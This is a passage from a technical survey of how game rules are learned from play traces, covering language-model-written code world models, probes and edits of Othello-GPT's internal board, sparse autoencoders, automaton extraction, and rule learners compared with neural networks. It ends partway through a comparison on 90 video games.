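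Bargaining is an exception. In this game, two players divide a set of items that each of them values differently. The description given to the language model is general advice about haggling, such as knowing one's limits and being patient. It does not mention the items or a limit on the number of offers. The program printed in the study has three kinds of item and a ten-turn limit, so these details came either from the traces or from the language model's training data. Code for Bargaining is public, so it may well have been in the training data.

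A code world model can thus draw on the text, the traces and the language model's training. Every run in the study had all three, so its results don't show how much could be learned from the traces alone. They do show that a language model can turn a description into a working simulator, with a handful of examples as a check. This is useful for anyone who has a rulebook, but it is only partly learning from traces.

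### One attempt by a small model

The repair loop also contributes to the results. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied what happens without it. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write a game's program in a single attempt. They trained it first on correct programs for 23 games and then by reinforcement learning, with an automatic checker's score as the reward. They tested it on seven other games.

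The checker has four levels. The first tests whether the program compiles and has the right functions. The second runs 100 random playthroughs to test whether the program crashes or gives two results for the same move. The third compares the program with about five short scenarios that a stronger language model derived from the rules. The fourth applies only to games with hidden information and tests the made-up histories.

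Training raised the small model's overall score from 47.3% to 53.2%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 66.7% on the same single-attempt test. These totals overstate the quality of the programs, since much of the credit is for code that runs. On the scenarios, which test the rules, the small model improved from 8.5% to 14.4%, and GPT-4o reached 33.8%. Neither model passed any of the gin rummy scenarios. Some failures may come from errors in the scenarios, which were not guaranteed to be correct. Even so, a program that compiles and never crashes can have most of its rules wrong, and a small model trained this way does not yet replace a large one with a repair loop.

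### Many small programs instead of one

Board games suit this method because their states are short lists of symbols and their rules are exact. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports that checked programs in such settings stay exact over 20 simulated steps, while errors accumulate in a neural network or a language model that predicts one step at a time. The paper limits this claim to worlds whose dynamics someone can write down. Video games are harder because many objects move at once, some at random, and there may be no rulebook.

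WorldCoder (2024) builds its program from recorded interaction. It looks for a single program that explains everything, as does Lehrach and colleagues' method, which borrowed WorldCoder's tree search. WorldCoder also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same effect. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue that searching for one large program is hopeless even for Atari games. Their system asks a language model for hundreds of small programs, each describing a single regularity. One might encode the rule that touching a skull kills the player, and another that moving left on a platform gives the player a horizontal velocity of −2.

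The PoE-World paper compares PoE-World with WorldCoder on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders and jumps over skulls to reach a key. Both systems received a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames that never earned a point. Separate software had already converted the images into lists of objects with positions and speeds. WorldCoder wrote fewer than 100 lines of code, and in its version of the game the player could fly around the map. PoE-World wrote more than 4,000 lines, which captured how platforms and ladders restrict movement. A planner using PoE-World reached the key in five of nine attempts, while one using WorldCoder never scored. On frames from random play, however, PoE-World predicted the complete next observation correctly only 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder.

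### How small laws represent chance

In Lehrach and colleagues' programs, chance is an extra player whose moves are dice rolls and card deals. The trace records these moves like any others, so the rest of the program can be deterministic. In many video games, however, the trace shows only the result of a random event. For example, it shows that a zombie stepped left but not that it could have stood still.

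PoE-World handles this by letting several small programs vote. ("PoE" stands for "product of experts".) Each program is itself deterministic. The system converts its answer into a probability distribution with a peak at the predicted value and a little probability everywhere else. If a program gives no value for some attribute, such as the zombie's position, it treats all values of that attribute as equally likely. The combined probability of a value v is then

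p(v) ∝ φ₁(v)^θ₁ × φ₂(v)^θ₂ × …

where φᵢ(v) is the probability that program i gives to v, θᵢ is that program's weight, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

For example, suppose one law predicts that a zombie steps left towards the player, and another predicts that it stays put. The first has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.5.

| Zombie's next move | "Steps towards the player" | "Stays put" | Combined |
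|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.68 |
| Stay | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

Together, the two contradictory laws produce a zombie that usually approaches and sometimes waits. PoE-World adjusts the weights to make the recorded transitions as probable as possible. If zombies in the record never waited, the second law's weight would fall towards zero. Each law's probabilities are raised to the power of its weight, and anything to the power of zero is 1, so the law would stop having any effect. PoE-World deletes laws whose weights become too small.

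PoE-World predicts each attribute separately, so it can predict combinations that never occur. For example, if an enemy moves either left or up at random, PoE-World would sometimes predict a diagonal move, because it treats horizontal and vertical speed as independent. Learned constraints that rule out impossible scenes can correct some of these errors. Without them, the planner reached the key in Montezuma's Revenge in only two of nine attempts.

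Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, use the same formula in their system, OneLife, but give each law a precondition. A law about zombies applies only when a zombie is present, and OneLife uses each prediction to adjust the weights of only the laws that contributed to it. The system had to learn a version of Crafter, a survival game with zombies, mining and toolmaking, from a single episode and without a rules text. Another language model explored the game with only general information about such games.

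To test OneLife, Khan and colleagues mixed the true next state with altered ones that break the rules, such as a tool appearing without the materials for it, giving 7 to 11 states to choose from. OneLife ranked the true state higher than a PoE-World baseline did on 16 of 23 game mechanics. The baseline used OneLife's exploration and its method of writing laws, so the two systems differ mainly in how they weigh and combine the laws. OneLife put the true state first in only 18.7% of cases, compared with 10.8% for the baseline, 8.5% for random guessing and none for WorldCoder. It picked the better of two plans in all three planning tests, though a rough model may be enough for that.

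### From object lists to screenshots

*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) returns to a single deterministic program. It selects the most informative transitions from Atari games and gives them to a language model with a "skill file", which describes the objects, the actions and the fixed layout, including wall coordinates. For Montezuma's Revenge, the paper reports a next-state prediction accuracy of 48.7%, against 0.3% for PoE-World. This figure covers only the player's position. A prediction counts as correct if it gives the exact pixel where the player ends up after holding the chosen action for eight frames.

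The gap between the two systems is much smaller in other tests. On states from a separate session of random play, Mind-Studio was right 16% of the time and PoE-World 5%. The 48.7% figure came from states that one particular planner visited. With a different language model as the planner, Mind-Studio's accuracy was zero and PoE-World's was 11%. Mind-Studio's better predictions did not help in the original comparison, where planners using either system completed five of the game's eight subgoals.

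Dong and colleagues also tested their method without the skill file. With their main language model, the accuracy of one-step predictions on new states fell from 46% to 24%, so about half of the original accuracy depended on information that did not come from the traces. With another language model, accuracy barely changed.

*From Watching to Playing* (Tong, Cui and colleagues, November 30, 2026) presents the newest system, PlaySmith, which starts from raw screenshots. Other systems from 2026, including OPINE-World, Tycho and Twin, also write world models as programs, but for games on a grid. PlaySmith learned eight browser games, such as Flappy Bird and Asteroids, from six recorded episodes each and a short description. It first trains a detector to find the objects and follow them from frame to frame. It then pairs each action with how far every object moved next. The player probably controls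 an object if its movement depends on the key pressed, while an object that moves the same way regardless is probably following the game's physics. The language model writes the program from these records.

PlaySmith needed the paired records to predict well. Its programs scored 0.84 out of 1 for predicting object positions one step ahead, but 0.54 without those records. Copying the previous frame scored 0.30. Three steps ahead, PlaySmith's score fell to 0.69, and in four of the eight games almost no simulation by any tested method stayed correct for five steps. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) found a similar weakness in programs for controlling a simulated robot arm, which often predicted the next step well but had the wrong law of motion.

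## What can be read out of a neural network trained on game traces?

If a code world model has the wrong law of motion, someone can find the faulty line. Othello-GPT has about 25 million weights instead of readable code, but researchers can now read the board from its internal activity, edit this internal board to change the moves the network predicts, and describe nearly half of the neurons in one layer as short rules. They understand only part of how the network computes the board from the moves.

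### A network that has seen only moves

In Othello, a player places a disc on an empty square to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips the trapped discs, which changes their colour. A move that flips nothing is illegal, and a player with no legal move misses a turn.

Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from a collection of about 140,000 championship games. They tested each version on games it had not seen, checking whether the move it rated most probable was legal. The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, and the championship version 5.17%. An untrained network did so 93.29% of the time.

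The network could have memorised games. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data with no games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never seen. The test rules out memorised sequences, but the network could still have memorised boards, because some of the same boards can arise from other openings.

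### Training a probe

For each move in a game, every layer of the network produces a list of 512 numbers, called activations. A probe takes one of these lists, x, and predicts the state of one square. The simplest kind is linear:

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

W is a table of weights with three rows and 512 columns. Multiplying it by x gives three scores, one for each possible state of the square. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three. For example, scores of 2, 0 and −1 become about 84%, 11% and 4%.

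To train the probe, researchers run the trained network on many games and compute the true board after each move with an ordinary Othello program. They then adjust W, but not the network's own weights, until the probe gives the true state a high probability. Li and colleagues trained their probes on 80% of the examples and measured the error rate on the rest.

They also trained a non-linear probe, which is itself a small neural network:

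p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which lets the probe combine activations in ways that a weighted sum cannot. On the version trained on random games, the linear probe misclassified about 20.4% of squares even at the best layer, while the non-linear probe misclassified about 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

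### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. Li and colleagues had labelled each square as black, white or empty, whereas Nanda and colleagues labelled it as empty, "mine" (held by the player about to move) or "yours" (held by the opponent). With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

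The change matters because the same disc switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn. If one activation is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, then the disc is black exactly when their product is +1. A non-linear probe can recover the colour, but a linear probe can't, because it can add the two numbers but not multiply them.

The linear colour probe that Nanda and colleagues tested scored 75%, which fits this explanation. About half of the squares in a typical position are empty, so a probe that recognised all the empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about three quarters of the time.

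| Probe | Labels | Error, trained network | Error, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 0.4% | 63% |

The table gives the lowest error at any layer. The first two rows are from Li and colleagues, and the last is from Nanda and colleagues.

Linear representations are also easier to trace through the network. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so researchers can split a linear reading of that total into each component's contribution. Nanda and colleagues used this to explain how the network identifies empty squares. A square is empty if nobody has played there, and the first layer's attention heads, which copy information between positions in the sequence, pass on which moves have occurred. After this step alone, a probe could tell empty squares from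 occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which also fits a board stored as "mine" and "yours".

### Editing the board

A network may not use everything that a probe can decode, so Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses the board to predict moves. They changed the network's activations until the probe decoded a different board. If the network uses the board, its predicted moves should then be the legal moves for the edited board.

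To turn a white disc on E6 black, for example, they repeatedly applied the update

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here B′ is the edited board, L measures how far the probe's output is from B′, and α is the step size. The derivative shows how to change each activation so that the probe's output moves towards B′. After a single edit, the next layer could restore the original disc from information left by earlier layers, so Li and colleagues repeated the edit at each later layer.

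If the edited board has five legal moves, the test compares them with the network's five most probable moves. Each wrong move counts as two errors, because the network has included an illegal move and left out a legal one. Measured against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, or about one wrong move in every 17 test cases.

Li and colleagues also edited boards into positions that no legal game can reach. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These positions were not in the training data, so the network could not have memorized their legal moves. This is the best evidence that it computes legal moves from a representation of the board.

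Nanda and colleagues obtained similar results with a much simpler edit. Each state of a square corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which the linear probe supplies. To make a disc "mine", they added a multiple of the "mine" direction at every layer:

x′ = x + αd

This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. Another probe could detect which discs the latest move had flipped, and subtracting the probe's direction reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

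However, the network does not rely on the board alone. From about the middle of a game, it sometimes gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this becomes more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when most squares are full and an empty square is increasingly likely to be legal. They suspect that the network has several ways of finding legal moves. Editing the board after move 30 still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the board matters in these later positions too.

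### Decoding a board is not the same as using it

A powerful probe might work out the board for itself from the list of moves, even if the network never did. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They train the same kind of probe on a control task, in which the labels are random. For a language model, this might mean giving each word a random part of speech. They then calculate

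selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that does well on both may just be good at memorising labels. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means we can't tell whether the probe has found the property or exploited something irrelevant. Linear probes tend to do better on this test. Hewitt and Liang found that they were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy at identifying parts of speech.

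Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74% on random parts of speech, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, though the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Random labels may still be easy to predict from the activations. If the activations identify the word, and each word always has the same random label, the probe only has to learn which label goes with which word. An Othello control task that gave each move a random label would have the same weakness, because the activations contain the latest move.

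As a different check, Li and colleagues trained probes on a network with random weights. Such a network still passes on some information about the moves, so probes do better than chance. But the non-linear probe misclassified 25.4% of squares, barely better than the linear one. If the probe had been working out the board by itself, it should have done better, so the comparison is good evidence that the network's representation of the board came from training. The matching baseline from Nanda and colleagues is less useful, because its error of 63% is worse than the 38% they got by always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game.

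The choice of labels can also lead researchers to miss information that the network contains. A researcher who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the board was mostly missing. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested whether the network keeps a second copy of the board that the probes had missed. They removed the directions their probe used for each square and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, so the layer they tested has no second linear copy, though it could still have a non-linear one.

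The editing experiments provide unusually strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves. A network does not necessarily use a board that a probe can decode, and in some chess networks the decoded board seems to have little effect on the choice of move.

### Finding features without choosing them first

A probe can find only what a researcher has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder tries to find the parts of a network's representation without labels. It approximates each list of activations as a sum:

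x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, each f(x) is the strength of that feature in this position, and b is a constant. Training penalises approximation error and the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at once. Ideally, each feature then has a meaning a person can recognise, such as "there is a knight on f3".

Nobody has a complete list of the features an autoencoder should find in an ordinary language model, but board games offer at least part of such a list. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders on an Othello network and a similar number on a chess network. They listed 128 facts about the Othello board, one for each colour on each square, and 768 about the chess board, one for each type of piece on each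 square.

Their coverage measure looks for the single feature that best matches each fact. It scores the match with F1, which is 1 if the feature is active in every position where the fact holds and in no others, and then averages the scores:

coverage = (1/|G|) × Σ (best F1 of any feature for fact g)

G is the list of facts. The reconstruction measure instead combines features. It first selects the features that correctly indicate a fact at least 95% of the time when they are active. It then uses whichever of these are active in new games to predict the board, and scores the whole prediction with F1.

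| Method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The difference between coverage and reconstruction shows what the features are like. For example, one feature might be active only when E6 and F6 both hold the player's discs. It would reliably show that E6 is "mine" but would miss every position in which E6 is "mine" and F6 isn't. Many such features could together be enough to reconstruct the board, though few would match a single square, so an auditor who looked at them one at a time would see only parts of positions.

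Some features describe more than the position of one piece. In the chess network, Karvonen and colleagues found one for a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) reports Othello features for whether a disc is stable. But many features reflect only surface details of the input. The scores also depend on the researchers' list of facts, so an autoencoder could find something important to the network without scoring higher for it.

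### Writing neurons as rules

Singh and colleagues studied individual neurons, the units within each layer whose activity depends on their input. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from the true board, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. Each tree reached its prediction through a series of at most four yes-or-no questions.

A path through the tree that leads to high activity can be written as a rule. For example, a neuron might respond when C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds the player's own disc (Singh and colleagues start their numbering at zero). These three squares lie on a diagonal, so the rule identifies a legal move. In a rule learner's notation, this is roughly `legal(c0) :- empty(c0), yours(d1), mine(e2)`.

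The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 (about 45%) well, explaining more than 70% of the variation in each neuron's activity. The remaining neurons may depend on more conditions than a small tree can hold or work only in groups.

Singh and colleagues then replaced the well-described neurons with their trees across whole layers, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the same neurons without replacing them, accuracy fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6, so the trees capture much of what these neurons contribute.

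In a more specific test, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each square that make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They switched off only the neurons linked to one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other did. The next table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 area.

| Effect on the legal move | Pattern linked to the neurons | Other pattern | Ratio |
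|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 6.2 points | 3.1 points | 2.0 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% | 4.4 |
| Probability falls below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% | 6.0 |
| Probability falls below 1% | 7.7% | 0.8% | 10 |

The paper's abstract describes the effect as about five to ten times stronger for the linked pattern, but this holds only for the strictest measures. With the squares near the centre included, the ratios are about two to four. Even in the best case, switching off the neurons left the move with more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of positions. The rules describe something the network does, but other parts of the network can produce the same moves.

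### A bag of heuristics

Singh and colleagues were extending an investigation from 2024 that had traced some of these rules by hand. One neuron in an early layer follows this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. (The opponent here is the player who has just moved, because the network is now predicting the other player's reply.)

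The rule is often right. A move to A4 commonly flips the discs on B4 and C4 because D4 already belongs to the same player. But the neuron's output doesn't depend on who owns the discs. If B4 belonged to the player who moved, nothing in that line would flip, but the neuron would still push C4 towards the wrong owner. Later layers usually correct the mistake. The rule applies only to these squares, so the network needs other neurons for the same situation elsewhere on the board.

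The researchers found many neurons like this. Some detected patterns that make a particular move legal, and together these neurons detected about three quarters of all such patterns almost perfectly. Others responded mainly to how far the game had progressed, which helps because some squares, such as the corners, are never legal in the first few moves. Their best guess was that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of independent local rules. They could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm.

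This finding is consistent with the evidence from probes and edits that the network represents the board. The heuristics describe how the network computes and uses that representation, and many unreliable heuristics can together produce an accurate one.

The finding conflicts with the idea that the network has learned the rules of Othello as a person would write them. A person needs one rule for flipping discs and applies it to every square and direction. The 60 playable squares have 960 different lines of discs that can make a move legal, and Othello-GPT seems to handle them with separate neurons. Someone who verified its rule for A4 would learn little about its rule for H5. A rule learner that uses variables for squares and directions could cover all 960 lines with a few rules.

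The network's design is part of the reason. An ordinary program would replay the game one move at a time, updating the board at each step. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer, the type of network used here, can't do this unless it has as many layers as the game has moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it has to do much of the computation in parallel. Even an exact algorithm would look like many local checks if it ran in parallel, so finding many local rules is weak evidence of a poor world model. Rules that are wrong in some positions are better evidence, because the network then gets those positions right only when other rules happen to compensate.

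The list of rules is also incomplete. Singh and colleagues cite work from 2025 that found circuits for passing changes of ownership from one move to the next, and these circuits are not local rules.

### When the predicted moves break the rules

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) divides illegal moves into those on an occupied square, those that flip no discs, and those that would be legal only for the other player. The total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

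If the network chose moves at random according to its own probabilities, it would break the rules about once in every 14 attempts at move 58. The error rate from Li and colleagues is much lower, at 0.01%, because it counts only the network's most probable move and is averaged over whole games.

Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three kinds of violation. Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without labelled examples of them. They measured how far the activations shift from one move to the next:

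d = ‖z(t) − z(t−1)‖

Here z(t) is the list of activations after move t. Each shift was compared with the typical shift at the same point in 2,000 legal games. A move scored high if the shifts from that move onwards were unusually small compared with those just before it. An illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the features of one type of sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations raised this to about 75%.

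This detector is too inaccurate to replace an Othello rulebook. It might be more useful where there is no rulebook, though it would still need normal sequences for comparison. Cao and colleagues found only a correlation and left open whether the size of the shift is related to how the network distinguishes legal from illegal moves.

### Other networks and other games

Most of this evidence comes from one small network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven types of language model on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of about 20 million random games, each model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

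Yuan and Søgaard argue that probes can pick up accidental correlations and reveal little about how a network's information is organised as a whole. They therefore compared networks directly, looking for a single linear transformation W that brings one network's activations, F₁, as close as possible to another's, F₂. If WF₁ closely matches F₂, the two networks arrange positions in much the same way. They report similarities of up to 99%, even when the method had no matched pairs of positions to learn from, and call this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than earlier work provided.

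The result shows that different networks converge on similar representations, but it is weaker evidence than the editing experiments that those networks represent a board. Yuan and Søgaard compared the final layers, which are closest to the predictions. Networks that predict nearly the same moves are likely to have similar final layers, even if they arrive at those predictions differently. Two networks could also have similar representations because both learned the same shortcut instead of a board.

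Unlike Othello-GPT, which predicts moves, a neural game simulator predicts how the game will respond to an action, so another program can practise without playing the real game. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examined two such simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read the positions of objects and the score from both, and non-linear probes did only slightly better. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed the predictions correspondingly. The two simulators have very different designs, so linear representations of a game's state are not limited to Othello or to transformers that predict moves.

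### Extracting an automaton

Probes and decision trees explain parts of a network, while automaton extraction is meant to replace the whole network with an explicit model. This makes it the closest counterpart to a rule learner among post-hoc explanations. The main difference is that a rule learner has to work from the recorded games, whereas an extraction program can query the network on any sequence. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known, but the L\* algorithm can find the smallest automaton efficiently if it can make queries.

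L\* uses two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a sequence is valid. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct and returns a counterexample if it isn't.

Suppose a network has learned which sequences are valid in Rock Paper Scissors over three rounds. L\* first queries the network on the empty sequence and every single round. All are valid, so it proposes an automaton with one state that accepts games of any length. A four-round game is a counterexample. L\* then looks for sequences that behave differently when the same moves follow them. Adding two rounds to a one-round game gives a valid game, but adding them to a two-round game makes it too long, so the two games must lead to different states. Continuing this way, L\* finds four states and a reject state.

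*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses a trained recurrent network to answer the queries. The network reads one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory. Membership queries are easy, because the network can classify the sequence. Equivalence queries are much harder, because there are infinitely many sequences to check.

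Weiss and colleagues therefore built a second, rough automaton by dividing the network's possible memory states into regions and treating each region as one state. They compared it with the automaton that L\* had proposed, and wherever the two disagreed on an input, they ran the network on that input to see which was right. If L\*'s automaton was wrong, they had a counterexample, and if the rough one was wrong, they divided one of its regions further. Every counterexample found this way is genuine, but agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network.

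The method recovered the exact original automaton from 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated automata. It also found errors in networks that had passed every test. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

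The method could not find an automaton to represent the same network in the time allowed because the network's behaviour was too irregular. L\* doesn't tolerate noise, so extraction from a network that has learned its task imperfectly tends to produce a very large automaton or none at all. More recent work still uses extraction on small problems. For example, *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) extracts automata from networks that track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones.

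Transformers such as Othello-GPT have no memory that they update symbol by symbol. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) therefore first simulates the transformer as a system that has such a memory, then applies L\* to the simulation. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that the result describes the simulation rather than the transformer. They instead use the transformer's own activations just before its output. In tests on small one-layer transformers, they recovered the correct automaton whenever the transformer had learned its task well.

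In one experiment, Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on valid sequences, much as Othello-GPT was trained only on legal games. These networks did not learn the reject state. For a language that consists only of ones, the extracted automaton agreed with the transformer on every test prediction examined, but the transformer was wrong on all of them. The automaton was thus a faithful explanation of a network that had learned the wrong language. Adriaensen and Maene also point out that a common measure of accuracy can give a perfect score to a network that never learned the reject state. It counts a sequence as rejected as soon as the network predicts that one symbol is invalid, so the network's later predictions don't affect the score.

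All these experiments used small artificial languages. L\* takes longer as the number of states grows, and an automaton for chess would be far too large to read even if extraction succeeded. Rules with variables avoid this problem. Extraction also recovers only the distinctions that affect the network's answers, so an automaton extracted from a network that judges legality in Rock Paper Scissors would leave out the score.

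## Which approach is more accurate, and which needs fewer games?

No study appears to have trained a rule learner and a neural network on identical game traces and scored both against the game's full specification. Flynn, who tested three rule learners in 2020, listed neural networks among the methods to try next. In the three closest published comparisons, the rule learner did far better, but the network had either too little data to learn from or a harder version of the task.

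### One video of Pac-Man

In *Finite Automata Extraction*, Goel, Guzdial and Sarkar (2025) trained both kinds of system on the same single gameplay video. In their system, FAE, a neural network divides each frame into a grid and finds the recurring images, or sprites. FAE then searches for a short program for each sprite, adding or removing one if-then rule at a time as long as this brings the predicted frames closer to the real ones. For example, it learned that the red ghost, Blinky, follows Pac-Man whenever Pac-Man is on the map.

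The neural competitor was GameGAN, which draws the next frame from the previous frame and the player's key press. A third system, Game Engine Learning, also writes if-then rules, but it starts with as many conditions as possible and removes some. The table gives results for predicting the next frame in a second video of each game. Image distance measures how different the generated frames look from real ones overall, and prediction error measures how far the predicted changes are from the real ones; lower is better for both.

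| System | Pac-Man image distance | Pac-Man prediction error | River Raid image distance | River Raid prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameGAN | 10.46 | 40.64 | 58.81 | 144.2 |
| Game Engine Learning | 0.39 | 6.91 | 0.32 | 82.85 |
| FAE | 0.28 | 7.06 | 0.25 | 83.03 |

According to Goel and colleagues, GameGAN could not learn anything better than a random model from so little data. Game Engine Learning simply repeated the frame it received, so its row shows the score for predicting that nothing changes. FAE's prediction error is slightly higher than that in both games. The experiment shows that one video is too little for GameGAN, but not that FAE predicts well. Guzdial, Li and Riedl (2017) had earlier reported in *Game Engine Learning from Video* that Game Engine Learning predicted future states significantly better than a neural network, so an advantage over a neural network in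 one game may not carry over to another.

Goel and colleagues also compared FAE's programs with correct reference programs written by hand. They couldn't do this for GameGAN, which has no program to compare. They count two of the four Pac-Man programs as correct. FAE's blue ghost disappears when Pac-Man eats it, whereas the real one turns into a pair of eyes, which the training video hardly showed. In River Raid, none of the four programs matches its reference. The player's bullets fly upwards, as they should, but vanish at three particular grid squares instead of when they hit a boat. The references are incomplete too, because FAE's rule language can't express random movement, which the blue ghosts in the real Pac-Man use.

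### One short sequence

In *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) took more care to give both sides the same information. Each system received a single sequence of fewer than 300 bits and had to predict its last step. The tasks were not games and included no player moves.

The Apperception Engine searches for a theory made up of starting facts, rules for how facts change, and constraints on which facts can hold together. It can also invent hidden objects. One sequence of letters began b, a, b, b, b, b, b, c, b, b, d, b, b, e. The engine's theory has three hidden cells that a pointer visits in turn. Two always hold b, and the third advances one letter at each visit, so the next letters are b, b, f.

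The tasks closest to games used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are either on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The other tasks used rhythms and tunes, and letter sequences from intelligence tests.

| Method | Cellular automata | Rhythm and music | Letter sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apperception Engine | 97.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
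| Always predict the same value | 8.6% | 2.5% | 26.7% |
| Predict no change | 29.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Feed-forward network | 15.5% | 1.3% | 17.9% |
| Recurrent network | 3.3% | 0.0% | 18.7% |

On the automata and the letter sequences, both networks did worse than predicting no change. Evans and colleagues attribute this to the "extreme paucity of training data", but argue that the comparison is fair because the engine also had only one sequence. The scoring also seems strict, since the low scores of the simple methods suggest that a prediction counted only if every cell was right. With 11 cells, a network that got each cell right 84% of the time would get the whole row right about 15% of the time.

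Evans and colleagues made a disputable choice in not using convolutional networks. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in the row, which they say would have helped significantly. They left it out because the engine had no information about which cells were neighbours. However, the engine's rules can't refer to particular cells, so any rule it learns applies to every cell. The plain networks had to learn from very few examples that all cells behave alike.

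Other assumptions mattered even more. When Evans and colleagues stopped requiring the engine to include constraints on which facts are incompatible, its accuracy on the automata fell from 97.3% to 5.3%. In the engine, a fact stays true until an incompatible fact replaces it. Without constraints, no facts are incompatible, so a cell that turns on counts as on forever, even after it switches off.

The results don't favour rule learners in general, either. A version of ILASP, from the family of systems that did best in the 2019 study of game rules, ran out of memory on all three kinds of task. For one automaton with 11 cells, its encoding of the problem was 6,464 megabytes, compared with 83 megabytes for the Apperception Engine's.

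### Ninety video games

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest gap between the two approaches. The study compared people, a system called EMPA and two neural networks on 90 simple video games. EMPA learns a game's rules in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which describes how each class of object moves, what happens when two objects touch, and how the game is won or lost. DDQN, the main neural network in the comparison, learns from screen images which action is likely to bring the most reward.

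Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency as

κ = (levels completed / levels in game) × (levels completed / steps to completion)

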